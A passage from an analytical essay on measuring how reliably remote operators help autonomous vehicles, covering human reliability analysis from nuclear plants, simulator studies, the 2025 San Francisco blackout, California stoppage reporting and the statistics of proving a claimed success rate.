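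Smaller fleets' records are even weaker evidence. Nuro's letter cites more than 1.7 million autonomous miles with no at-fault incidents. Under the same invented assumptions, a fleet would meet 3.4 demands over that distance and have a 71% chance of a clean record even if its operators resolved none of them.

A very large fleet could provide better evidence. Over 270 million miles, the distance in Waymo's latest analysis, the same assumptions give about 0.5 crashes at a 99% success rate and 11 at 80%. An investigator could tell these apart, but only by identifying which crashes followed an unresolved demand, because 11 would again be too few to notice in the fleet's total. The investigator would also need a count of demands, because 11 crashes could come from 540 demands with a success rate of 80% or from 10,800 with a rate of 99%.

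### When a developer can decline the credit

The best reply to these critics is that a developer who claims no credit for remote intervention does not need to prove an intervention rate. The argument is sound where the facts support it. The clearest example is Aurora's requirement that its trucks stay safe even if no remote human responds.

The reply holds only if the safety case still works when the operator's success rate is set to zero. The remaining risk then has to include vehicles that stay where they stopped until somebody reaches them in person. That risk may be acceptable for a truck that can always pull off the freeway, but less so for robotaxis like those caught in the San Francisco blackout.

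A fleet's low crash rate does not establish that its vehicles are safe without remote help, because operators were working when the crashes were counted. Any crashes they prevented are missing from the total. A developer that wants to claim no credit for their help needs evidence of what its vehicles do when an operator does not respond.

Declining to claim credit for remote operators discounts their benefits but doesn't account for the harm from wrong answers, such as the one in the red-light case. A developer that claims no benefit still has to show that wrong answers are rare or that its vehicles reject them. When Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, he accepted that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may provide important redundancy, but warned that they can introduce new risks without proper safeguards.

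### Where critics overreach

A cautious vehicle may be safer because it requests help at every confusing traffic cone, so some critics are wrong to treat frequent requests as a sign of danger. Koopman himself thinks Cruise's dependence on remote staff should never have been a scandal. He argues that unnecessary requests cost money and delay trips, while too few requests may leave a vehicle doing something dangerous. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) reports that three people who got in touch after the February hearing seemed pleased that Waymo had been caught out. They had learned that the company employs remote helpers, some of them overseas, which is very little evidence of whether the help works.

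Markey's office also overstates the danger of latency. It acknowledges that no research has identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous, and the 300-millisecond figure it cites comes from work on remote driving. Yet it concludes that average delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds expose "serious risks". According to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*, Markey said at the hearing that Waymo's staff might need to intervene "in a split second". Waymo's staff take seconds to answer on average, and presumably spend most of that time thinking, so a faster connection would not make split-second rescues possible. An agent in Michigan made the Austin error, so a ban on overseas operators would not have prevented it.

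Requiring measured evidence before giving any credit for remote intervention is also difficult in practice. Field evidence comes from operating vehicles, so a new service has none. The service could start with zero credit, either by keeping a safety driver aboard or by operating only where the vehicle needs no remote help, and then earn credit for one hazard at a time. This would work reasonably well for blocked lanes, which are common. But if a fleet meets a hazard only a few times a year, the developer might replace the software several times before there were enough cases to judge the intervention.

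## Estimating operator reliability without field data

The nuclear industry has long had a similar shortage of evidence. Serious accidents are too rare for safety analysts to measure how often control-room crews mishandle them, so specialists estimate the failure rate in advance using human reliability analysis (HRA). They study the task, take error probabilities from similar work and check what they can in simulators. For remote operators, HRA would give a new service a starting value for its credited intervention rate, whereas critics would start from zero. Whether that is reasonable depends on the accuracy of the estimates, which nuclear researchers have tested against real crews.

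### How analysts arrive at an estimate

Analysts begin with a particular situation and a definition of failure. Interviews are one possible source of situations. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 situations that could trouble a driverless shuttle, collected by interviewing 13 traffic, bus, event and safety staff at an exhibition centre in Birmingham, England, about the shuttle's planned route. In one, an unattended horse is standing in the road, and an analyst could estimate how reliably a remote operator would deal with it. In another, a stag jumps a fence and dashes into the road, leaving no time for remote help, so the operator should get no credit.

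The analyst then divides the operator's task into steps, such as noticing a request, understanding the scene, choosing a response and entering it. Each step gets a base error probability, which many methods multiply by factors for conditions such as time pressure, workload and a poor interface. In *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, named after two databases of simulator results, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021) multiply the steps' probabilities of success, as in the chain of a remote intervention, and subtract the product from one to get the probability of error.

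An operator can also take the right actions too late. NRC's current method calculates the probability of this separately, by comparing the spread of times that crews need with the time available (Chang, 2024, *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*).

Base error probabilities for remote operators are hard to find. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) had no suitable figures from driving, so it used a 1983 handbook written mainly for nuclear plants and arrived at an error probability of between 0.01 and 0.3 for a remote operator who directs a manoeuvre or chooses between paths.

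Suppose a robotaxi has stopped in a traffic lane just beyond a bend and asks a remote assistant to choose a path to the kerb. The assistant has 60 seconds. Every figure in the table is an assumption, though the base value for choosing a path is the lowest in Grabbe and colleagues' range.

| Step | Base error probability | Adjustment | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 0.001 | × 2 for a busy shift | 0.002 |
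| Understand the scene | 0.01 | × 3 for a poor camera view | 0.03 |
| Choose a safe path | 0.01 | × 2 for time pressure | 0.02 |
| Enter the path | 0.001 | none | 0.001 |

Together, the steps have a 5.2% chance of error. Suppose half of all error-free answers reach the vehicle within 30 seconds and 95% within 60 seconds, so 5% come too late. The operator then succeeds in about 90% of these demands (0.948 × 0.95).

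That figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Chang reports that crews' times usually fit a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. In one set of nuclear experiments, the 95th percentile was as much as six times the median. If the remote assistant's times had that ratio, 26% of answers would be late and the success rate would be 70%, even with the median still at 30 seconds. If the timing stayed as first assumed but the error probability for choosing a path were 0.3, the top of the range, the success rate would be 64%.

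The calculation also leaves out demands that produce no request.

### Tests against control-room crews

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* describes the larger of two tests of these methods. Fourteen licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts used various HRA methods to predict how often crews would fail at defined tasks. The crews did not know the scenarios beforehand. The staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions, and the experts who reviewed the predictions did not yet know the crews' results.

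Each type of accident had a standard version and a harder one. The table shows some of the failure counts from *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*. A steam generator is a heat exchanger that uses the reactor's heat to make steam.

| Task | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate a leaking steam generator | Standard | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and isolate a leaking steam generator | Broken steam line and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
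| Shut off a partly open relief valve within five minutes | Display showed "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a partly open relief valve within five minutes | Display showed "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Standard | 0 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Weak pump and two of three level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |

(NRC's summary differs slightly, and has every crew succeeding at the first task.)

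A single misleading display changed the result of the valve task from every crew succeeding to every crew failing, so an average of 50% would describe neither situation. A remote operator who sees the road only through the vehicle's own sensors could be misled in much the same way. The failure rates are not typical of nuclear plants, because some scenarios were deliberately hard and the deadlines were often stricter than those in a plant's safety analysis. Some crews that missed a deadline completed the task soon afterwards.

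Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the analysts' predictions differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 for the leaking steam generator accidents and about 10 for the loss of cooling water. Analysts generally gave the hardest tasks the highest failure probabilities, but many of those were still too low to fit the crews' results. Some analyses gave similar failure probabilities to tasks that no crew failed and tasks that most crews failed.

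Predictions for the easier tasks mostly fell within the range consistent with the crews' results, but this is weak support because the range was so wide. Where no crew failed, it spanned a factor of about 1,000. Crews with a true failure rate of 1% would have an 87% chance of getting through 14 attempts without a failure, and crews with a rate of 0.1% would have a 99% chance. The study is therefore a fair test of predictions of frequent failure, but it can hardly test a prediction of 99% success.

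No method's estimates were consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic. NRC says this matters in practice because regulators often assume that certain methods produce pessimistic, and therefore safe, estimates. A developer could not ensure a safe estimate just by choosing a method that is thought to be pessimistic.

Analysts were too pessimistic about recovery from an earlier failure, as they commonly assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. The seven crews that did not start emergency cooling in time to keep the steam generators from running dry all started it within the next 25 minutes, as the plant's condition changed and they received new information. A remote operator might likewise correct a mistake if the vehicle sends a clearer picture, but probably not if it only repeats the same prompt.

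The second test took place on the training simulator of an American plant. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) compared the performance of four crews with predictions from nine teams of analysts. This time, at least two teams used each of the main methods, and the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew and interview the trainers. Predictions from teams using the same method were usually within a factor of ten of each other, and most teams ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty. Many still underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task, which all four crews failed.

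Estimates of the human error rate varied most for the easiest task, spanning about three orders of magnitude. Liao and colleagues suggest that specialists do not agree on how often people fail when conditions are good. This is a problem for remote assistance, where a developer may want to claim a very low error rate for a clear prompt in good weather.

Liao and colleagues also found that small differences in the assumed time available can greatly change an estimate. In the robotaxi example, reducing the assumed time from 60 to 45 seconds would lower the estimated success rate from 90% to 79%.

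Even close agreement between teams could be misleading. NRC found that teams with similar totals sometimes disagreed about whether crews were more likely to misjudge the situation or to carry out the response badly. If two consultants both estimated a 5% failure rate for a remote operator but disagreed in this way, one might advise the developer to improve the camera view and the other to redesign the controls. At least one would probably be wrong about the main risk.

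### What the nuclear regulator's database has yielded

The NRC first tried to learn about operator errors from reports of real events. Its researchers had analysed only about 20 events when the project ended in 2011, according to *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018). All of them involved significant human problems, so nobody could calculate an error rate without knowing how often other crews had succeeded.

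The replacement, SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), collects results from the simulator training that nuclear crews already do. Each data point records how one crew performed one expected response, such as noticing that a pump has stopped. Instructors describe the conditions before the crew starts, including the crew's workload and whether it has a procedure that specifies what to look for, and plant staff enter the result afterwards. Plants can choose whether to take part, and NRC offers them the software free because it also helps them plan and review training.

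The database grew from about 7,000 data points in 2015 to 25,000 in 2018, and NRC has released part of what it had collected by March 2019. Chang reports that crews missed signals mostly because they had to notice them without a procedure directing them to look. In one exercise, 1 of 14 crews failed to notice that a pump had stopped, although the instructors had not foreseen anything that would make this difficult. The distinction probably matters for remote operators too, because answering a prompt is a different task from noticing that a vehicle is in trouble when it has sent no alert. An estimate for the first task should not be used for the second.

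Chang and Franklin report that an early analysis did not find the pattern NRC staff expected, in which errors increase slowly as adverse conditions accumulate and then jump once there are enough of them.

Kim and colleagues calculate that SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions for each type of mental task, so even with 25,000 data points, most combinations have little or no data. Analysts have to pool results from similar situations, using statistical tests or their own judgement to decide which situations are similar.

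HuREX, a South Korean database, had 45,000 entries from the simulator of one reactor design by 2021. Kim and colleagues assume that its error rates apply directly only to work with the same procedures and interface, and that analysts must otherwise study the differences. By this standard, a robotaxi company should not simply take its error rates from a nuclear database. But it could collect data the way SACADA does, recording the conditions of each practice prompt before the operator sees it and the result afterwards, whether right or wrong.

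### Simulator studies of remote operators

Researchers have studied how delay, workload and awareness of the scene affect remote operators. But Grabbe and colleagues consider this research fragmented and say it does not show how many vehicles one person can reliably supervise.

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to act as remote operators watching videos from three, five, seven or nine automated vehicles, for 15 minutes with each fleet size. The participants had to spot vehicles that were stuck or no longer driving themselves, and assign them to an imaginary colleague. Each vehicle presented a situation designed to prompt an intervention about once every ten minutes, so nine vehicles would produce 13 or 14 in a session, or nearly one a minute.

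When a vehicle asked for help, participants intervened 92% of the time. This figure is unsuitable as a credited intervention rate because it counts vehicles they passed on, whether or not anyone then solved the problem. When a vehicle did not ask, participants left it alone 94% of the time. This figure is even harder to interpret because some vehicles stopped without giving a reason, so it seems to combine cases where participants were right to wait with cases where they missed a vehicle that needed them.

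Bogg and Birrell also tested an alert that turned the border of a vehicle's video amber after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. Without the alert, participants intervened more often, both when the vehicle needed help and when it did not, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems. They think the alert had reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. If so, the alert may prevent necessary interventions as well as needless ones. A developer that changes its operators' screens should therefore not assume that an old error estimate still holds.

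Results from such experiments are hard to apply to a real control centre. The participants expected problems, which probably made them more alert, and they met one every minute or so. A real operator may answer routine prompts for hours before a dangerous one arrives. Fifteen-minute sessions are also too short to show much about fatigue late in a shift, and nobody could be hurt, so participants had no reason to panic or fear blame. These differences could make simulator results too optimistic. But the participants were only playing the role of operator, and experienced staff might do better.

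Nuclear simulator results also come from licensed teams who follow written procedures and often have many minutes to act, whereas a remote assistant may have to decide alone within seconds. Even for nuclear plants, Chang and Franklin say that analysts should adjust simulator error rates before applying them to real accidents, because stress, crew composition and the definition of success may differ. For driving, Grabbe and colleagues accept experience from other fields as a starting point but say that it cannot simply be transferred.

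### How much credit an estimate can support

An estimate made this way can justify a provisional credit if the developer states a wide range and uses its pessimistic end. In the robotaxi example, the estimated failure rate was 10%. Competent teams using the same method can differ by a factor of ten, so a range of 3% to 30% would be reasonable. In the safety case, the developer should therefore credit the operator with resolving 70% of these demands rather than 90%. The range should extend further, possibly to no credit, where the vehicle's cameras could mislead the operator, because analysts did worst on such tasks.

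A claim of 99% reliability would need better evidence. If one team estimates a failure rate of 1% and another could just as easily have estimated 10%, the estimate cannot establish whether the operator falls above or below HSE's boundary for low-integrity arrangements.

The analysis is more useful for deciding what to measure first. In the example, late answers contribute about as much to failure as all the errors combined, so the assumption about slow responses strongly affects the result. A developer could start checking that assumption within days by timing routine requests, although real demands may take longer to answer. The probability of choosing an unsafe path beyond a bend might remain an assumption for years. Field data can therefore replace some assumptions in an estimate long before there are enough real demands to test the whole estimate.

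A fair objection is that provisional figures tend to become permanent. A developer can reduce that risk by stating in advance when it will use field results to update the estimate, usually by Bayesian methods, and what result would make it withdraw the credit. Until the estimate is updated, the public bears the risk that it is wrong. If the service would be acceptably safe only with the credit, its safety depends on a figure not yet tested on the road.

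## What counts as a timely and successful intervention

A developer can start testing its estimate as soon as its vehicles are on the road, if it records the necessary data. All seven companies that answered Senator Markey log their remote sessions, but such logs can be incomplete. At Aurora, according to Interiano, recording begins when a remote assistance specialist opens the software. Such a recording omits any wait before that point and every demand for which the truck never requested help.

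### A record of one demand

An intervention is timely and successful if the operator gives a correct answer and the machine carries it out within the time available. That time runs from the start of the demand to the last moment when help can prevent harm.

Suppose a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane just beyond a bend, and a reviewer judges that it has to be out of the lane within 60 seconds. These invented times show what the record would contain:

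| Event | Seconds since the need arose |
|---|---|
| The vehicle stops in the lane | 0 |
| It raises a request | 12 |
| An operator connects after a wait in the queue | 20 |
| The vehicle receives a path to the kerb | 38 |
| The vehicle is clear of the lane | 55 |
| The time available ends | 60 |

The response time, measured from the request until the vehicle receives a usable answer, is 26 seconds, and the intervention succeeds with 5 seconds to spare. If the vehicle had taken 20 seconds to make its request, the response time would still be 26 seconds, but the vehicle would clear the lane after 63 seconds, which is too late. A developer that logged only response times could not distinguish these cases.

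The record should also include the type of hazard, whether the answer was correct, and the outcome. Correctness and outcome should be recorded separately, because a wrong answer may do no harm, as in Austin, and a correct one has no effect if the vehicle rejects it.

*In-use safety monitoring requirements for remote operation* (Forrest, Head and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar list for British trials of automated vehicles. It recommends logging the time between a vehicle's request and the operator's action, and the range and spread of latency as well as its value. It also treats "operator does not intervene when required" as a hazardous event in its own right, to be detected with measures such as time to collision, which is how long a vehicle has before it hits something if nothing changes course. Such measures could reveal some demands that produced no request, but they would not explain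 why the operator failed to act. For example, investigators could discover that an operator trusted the vehicle too much only by looking into the event afterwards.

The first and last times in the table are the hardest to fill in. A vehicle cannot log the start of a problem it has not recognised, and someone has to judge when the available time would have run out, because the harm usually did not happen. A reviewer can estimate both times from sensor recordings, but should do so before finding out how long the operator took. Otherwise, a reviewer who knows that an intervention took 70 seconds might be biased towards estimating that 75 seconds were available.

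The deadline also depends on the surroundings. Forrest and colleagues point out that a vehicle stranded on a busy road is a much greater risk than a machine stranded in a warehouse, so a warehouse robot's operator could take far longer and still succeed. Other people can also create a deadline. *When Stopping Fails* includes a 2025 case in which a food delivery robot blocked a fire engine. Such a robot may endanger nobody until the fire engine arrives, so the time available should be counted from then.

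### Why an average is not enough

Suppose each hazard leaves 10 seconds for an answer, and operators answer 950 of 1,000 requests in 3 seconds and the other 50 in 45 seconds. Then 5% of the answers arrive 35 seconds too late, but the mean, the median and the 95th percentile are all within the limit. The mean is (950 × 3 + 50 × 45) ÷ 1,000 = 5.1 seconds. The median is 3 seconds, and so is the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of answers arrive.

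The share of demands answered within 10 seconds could be much lower than 95%. Difficult scenes take longer to understand, so slow answers may be concentrated among the requests that matter most. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were demands and 40 of those got slow answers, only 60% of demands would be answered in time.

Developers need to record both speed and accuracy for each event, because they can't calculate the share of answers that are both timely and correct from separate rates. If 95% of answers are in time and 95% are correct, the share that are both could be anywhere from 90% to 95%, depending on how many of the late answers are also wrong.

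Real response times can be very uneven. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026) uses data on how long human shuttle drivers in Atlanta took to respond to trip requests. The median was 18 seconds, but a few very slow drivers raised the mean to 43 seconds. In extreme cases, a driver took longer to respond than to reach the passenger. These drivers were not remote operators, but the nuclear crews' times had a similar tail of slow responses.

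Markey asked the companies for the average and worst-case delays from a vehicle's request to the start of human interaction, and from the human's input to the vehicle's action. None of them gave a worst case. Waymo came closest to answering, saying that the average time between a request and the delivery of advice, including transmission and the agent's own work, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo also reported a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for operators in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and May Mobility reported latency generally between 100 and 140 milliseconds.

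With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, transmission would account for only 0.3 seconds of a 5.1-second response. Waymo's average could be the result of operators always answering within 6 seconds, or of one request in twenty waiting for 45 seconds. Readers could tell which only if Waymo published the distribution of response times, or at least the share of answers that arrived within a stated limit for each hazard.

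### Requests withdrawn before an answer

Waymo's vehicles resolve most of their requests for help before an agent answers. The way a developer counts such requests can therefore affect its success rate more than anything the agents do.

Suppose vehicles raise 1,000 requests and resolve 800 of them alone. Operators answer the other 200, getting 190 right and 10 wrong. The developer could truthfully report that 99% of requests ended well (990 of 1,000), but the operators' success rate is 95% (190 of 200). The combined figure could also stay the same while operators got worse. If better software let the vehicles resolve 900 requests alone, and operators answered 90 of the other 100 correctly, the combined figure would still be 99%, but the operators' error rate would have doubled from 5% to 10%.

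Leaving out every withdrawn request would be a mistake too, because some of them are failures.

| What happened before an answer arrived | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle found a safe solution, and the situation was never a demand | Leave it out of the human success rate and report the number separately |
| The vehicle withdrew its request and then did something dangerous | Failed demand |
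| The situation was a demand, and the time available ran out | Failed demand, even if nobody was hurt |
| The situation was a demand, and somebody at the scene dealt with it | Failed demand for the operator |

The reviewer should judge whether a situation was a demand by the conditions when the vehicle requested help, not by the outcome. A vehicle that stops waiting and enters a junction on a wrong assumption may happen to meet no traffic. A reviewer who looked only at the outcome would count this as a problem the vehicle had solved.

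Leaving withdrawn requests out of the timing figures also makes operators look faster than they are. If a vehicle withdraws a request after 20 seconds, the developer knows only that the answer would have taken longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Suppose operators would answer 500 requests in 3 seconds and another 500 in 45 seconds, but vehicles withdraw 400 of the slow ones after 20 seconds. The log then contains 600 answers, 83% of which took less than 10 seconds, although only 50% of all requests were answered that quickly.

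The simplest remedy is to choose the time limit first and count every request still open when it expires as late. Requests withdrawn before the limit remain uncertain, so the developer could calculate the rate twice, once counting them all as late and once counting them all as on time, and report both results.

### The San Francisco blackout

Remote help can slow down when many vehicles need it at once, as happened during the San Francisco power cut on December 20, 2025. Waymo told California's regulator that some traffic lights had gone dark by noon, but that its vehicles had no notable trouble with them until about 5 pm, when requests for help surged and responses slowed. By then it had been calling some cars back for two hours because its own facilities had lost power. It suspended service just before 6 pm and resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

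Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area at some point, and together they made the 1,593 long stops that Waymo disclosed. Fewer than 4% of these ended with people retrieving the vehicle, and some of the retrieved vehicles had parked out of the way of traffic.

The filing does not give response times for a typical day or for that evening. Each stop lasted two minutes or more, so together the stops must have lasted at least 53 hours. That total includes vehicles held up by ordinary congestion, so nobody can use it to calculate how long vehicles waited for an operator.

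*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account. The agency identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, so suspending the service did not immediately clear the streets. First responders documented moving at least four vehicles, while Waymo knew of two. SFMTA thinks its records undercount the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also says the vehicles' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

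A log of remote sessions could easily miss one of these incidents. An ambulance set out at 5:14 pm and met a disabled Waymo vehicle on the way. City staff called the company's hotline for first responders at 5:28 to ask it to move the vehicle, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late. The need for help arose when the ambulance reached the vehicle, and a person, rather than the vehicle, requested it. If the vehicle had also requested help with a dark traffic light, its log might show only a slow response to a routine request. A complete record would therefore include hotline calls and how long each caller waited.

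Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total, and spent most of that time on hold. One call took 53 minutes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that city supervisors questioned Waymo about the waits in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo explained that the surge in requests had delayed both its remote assistance and its answers on the hotline. The hotline was therefore a poor backup, because it failed at the same time as remote assistance.

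Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems fair, since the vehicles were designed to wait for an answer and did so. It also means that developers should report response times during surges separately, because an hour like this one would barely change a yearly average but may contain many of the year's late answers to real demands.

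Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Both changes should shorten the queue in another blackout, and response times during that blackout would show whether they did.

### What California's stoppage count leaves out

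The 120-second threshold comes from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Companies must report each stoppage event that meets this threshold individually, along with monthly averages and medians for all events of 30 seconds or more.

The commission chose a middle course. Its staff had proposed that companies report every time a vehicle reached a minimal risk condition. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only vehicles that someone had to retrieve, while San Francisco suggested that reporting every call for remote assistance could also help. The figure for the blackout would have been at most 64 under the companies' proposal, instead of 1,593. San Francisco's suggestion would have revealed how many requests the vehicles made, which is still unknown.

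One strength of the measure is that timing starts when the vehicle stops, so it includes any delay before the vehicle requests help. Companies must also report whether the vehicle was blocking, among other things, an intersection, a bus or a fire station exit, and an assessor could use this to sort the events by hazard.

However, companies report very little about the operator's part in an event. They report whether the vehicle resumed its journey after remote guidance, but not when it requested help, when the agent answered or whether the answer was correct. The commission requires an "average response time", but this is the time from the stop until staff reach the vehicle in person. A vehicle that has 60 seconds to leave a lane and takes 90 has failed, but it appears only in the monthly figures. A dangerous answer can even improve the statistics, because the stop ends sooner when an agent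 wrongly tells a waiting vehicle to go, as happened in Austin.

Waymo's objection that only expert review can show whether a vehicle needed help is fair, since a vehicle that drives off after an answer might have driven off anyway. The commission seems to have recognised this difficulty. For the first three months of 2025, it had companies already offering paid rides report every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the vehicle had needed help. This was to give the companies time to work out how to identify the stops where it had.

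But the objection applies to the count of events, not their timing. A company can record when a vehicle stopped, requested help and received a response without deciding whether the help was necessary. Experts could estimate how often help was needed by reviewing a large enough random sample of stops.

Waymo and an industry association also warned that data on routine stops could mislead the public. The commission called this concern premature because it could decide later how much of the data to publish and in what form.

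### What a safety driver in the car can reveal

Logs are weakest on mistakes that neither the vehicle nor the operator noticed. One way to find them is to put a second person in the car. Vay, a German company that rents out cars and has remote drivers deliver them, did this while training its staff in Las Vegas. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, analysed the results. (Hans works for Vay.)

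Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 km on public roads from a control station with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. They had ordinary driving licences and had completed Vay's standard training programme. A safety driver sat in the car and took over if the trainee broke a traffic rule, created a potentially unsafe situation or departed from an intention announced beforehand. Hans and Adamy used video to sort these interventions by cause. After excluding those due to technical faults or other road users' mistakes, they counted 183, or one every 78 km.

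| What the remote driver did | Interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Did not respond in time to other road users or obstacles | 69 | 38% |
| Began to leave the lane | 41 | 22% |
| Braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light | 35 | 19% |
| Misjudged a light that was changing to red | 14 | 8% |
| Other errors | 24 | 13% |

The safety driver's view did not depend on the car's cameras or the remote driver's screens, so they could catch errors that the remote driver never noticed. Because trainees also said aloud what they saw and intended, the researchers could often tell where an action had gone wrong. Drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience braked too late for a sign or light 27 times, and in 25 of those cases they had already seen it and called it out. An ordinary log would show the late braking, but not that the driver had seen the sign or light. Hans and Adamy suggest that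 these drivers may have braked late because a remote driver cannot feel the car slow down.

Trainees improved quickly, and most of the decline in interventions came in the first 400 km. They braked too late at 6 mph or more once every 165 km during their first 200 km, and once every 1,270 km after that. Some of this improvement may reflect a change in who was driving, because only 16 of the 25 trainees in the first stage contributed to the last.

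None of this gives a success rate, because the study counts errors per kilometre and nobody counted the situations that the drivers handled correctly. It is also uncertain whether an intervention prevented harm, since the safety driver acted before the outcome was known. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) therefore grades the same 183 interventions by what might have happened without them. Hans and Adamy saw a significant chance of damage to the car in only two, and in one of those the damage could have been serious. In at least 22 others, the error would have forced another road user into an emergency manoeuvre or amounted to a severe violation, such as running a red light. At least 104 involved milder errors, such as failing to stop at a stop sign when nobody would have had to brake hard.

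The drivers failed once every 78 km if every intervention counts as a failure, but about once every 7,100 km if only the two most serious ones do. A developer that chose what to count after seeing the results could make its operators look about 90 times better, so it needs to define a demand before it collects the data.

The same study looked for warning signs that a company could still measure without a safety driver. In a separate set of drives covering 2,644 km, some of them with nobody in the car, Hans and Adamy found 558 cases of harsh braking. They regard these as possible signs that a safety driver might have had to step in. Harsh braking is an ambiguous sign, though, because braking hard for a child may be the right response, and a driver who never sees the child will not brake at all.

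These results do not transfer directly to remote assistance. Vay's trainees drove continuously, so they did not have to handle a queue of requests or make sense of a scene they had just joined. They also drove only in daylight, without rain, and on roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph. But a robotaxi company could use the same arrangement while it still has safety drivers in its cars. Remote assistants would answer requests as usual, while the safety driver noted each time the vehicle needed help but sent no request, and stepped in when an answer was wrong. The company would then have a record of missing requests and dangerous answers before it carried passengers without a driver.

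## How many interventions a claimed rate needs

Even a complete log can contain too few demands to support a developer's claim. The number needed depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out.

### A run without failures

Let p be the chance that an operator fails a demand. If demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs a run so long that operators who fail at that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

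(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 10%, n is 28.4, so the developer needs 29 consecutive successes. Collins (2010) gets the same number in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide to reliability testing. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 successes, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug-safety specialists use, called the rule of three. After n cases without an event, the upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n.

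*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the operators are good enough.

The same arithmetic once made road testing look impractical. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a fatal event to show that it does better. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive that far. Waymo's latest crash analysis covers more than 270 million miles, so distance is less of an obstacle now. But a large fleet can drive very far and still meet few demands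 of a particular kind.

### When some interventions fail

A developer whose operators have failed a few times can still support a claim, but needs more demands. The exact binomial method finds the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n demands is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n demands fail. The table gives the smallest n for each claim.

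| Failures seen | To show failure below 10% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 76 | 773 | 7,752 |

Three failures in 773 demands give an observed success rate of 99.6%, but only just support a claim of 99%. The usual formula, which adds a margin of error on each side of the observed rate, does not work for very reliable operators because it gives 100% plus or minus zero after any run without failures, even one of only five demands. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020) recommends exact or Bayesian methods instead for samples of fewer than 20 to 40.

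Operators have to be better than the claim to have a good chance of proving it. If they fail 0.5% of demands, a claim of at least 99% success is true, but they have only a 22% chance of handling 299 demands without a failure. Allowing up to three failures in 773 demands raises their chance of passing to 46%.

The developer should choose between these plans before it sees the results. A guide from ASTM, a standards body, starts from the requirement and the confidence level, then calculates the sample size and the number of failures allowed. A developer that instead waits for 299 successes in a row will eventually get them, even if its operators fail 2% of demands. At that rate, it would take about 21,000 demands on average, including about 420 failures.

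The table also makes no distinction between telling a vehicle to go when it should wait and holding it back when it should go. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines a similar problem in a software monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Distinguishing the two errors in the log made no difference as long as the monitor never failed. But after a single failure, an assessor who took the type of error into account could need about a thousand times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who ignored it. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number of successes was enough. The method is deliberately pessimistic, but it suggests that a log should record the type of each error.

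### Millions of requests, few demands

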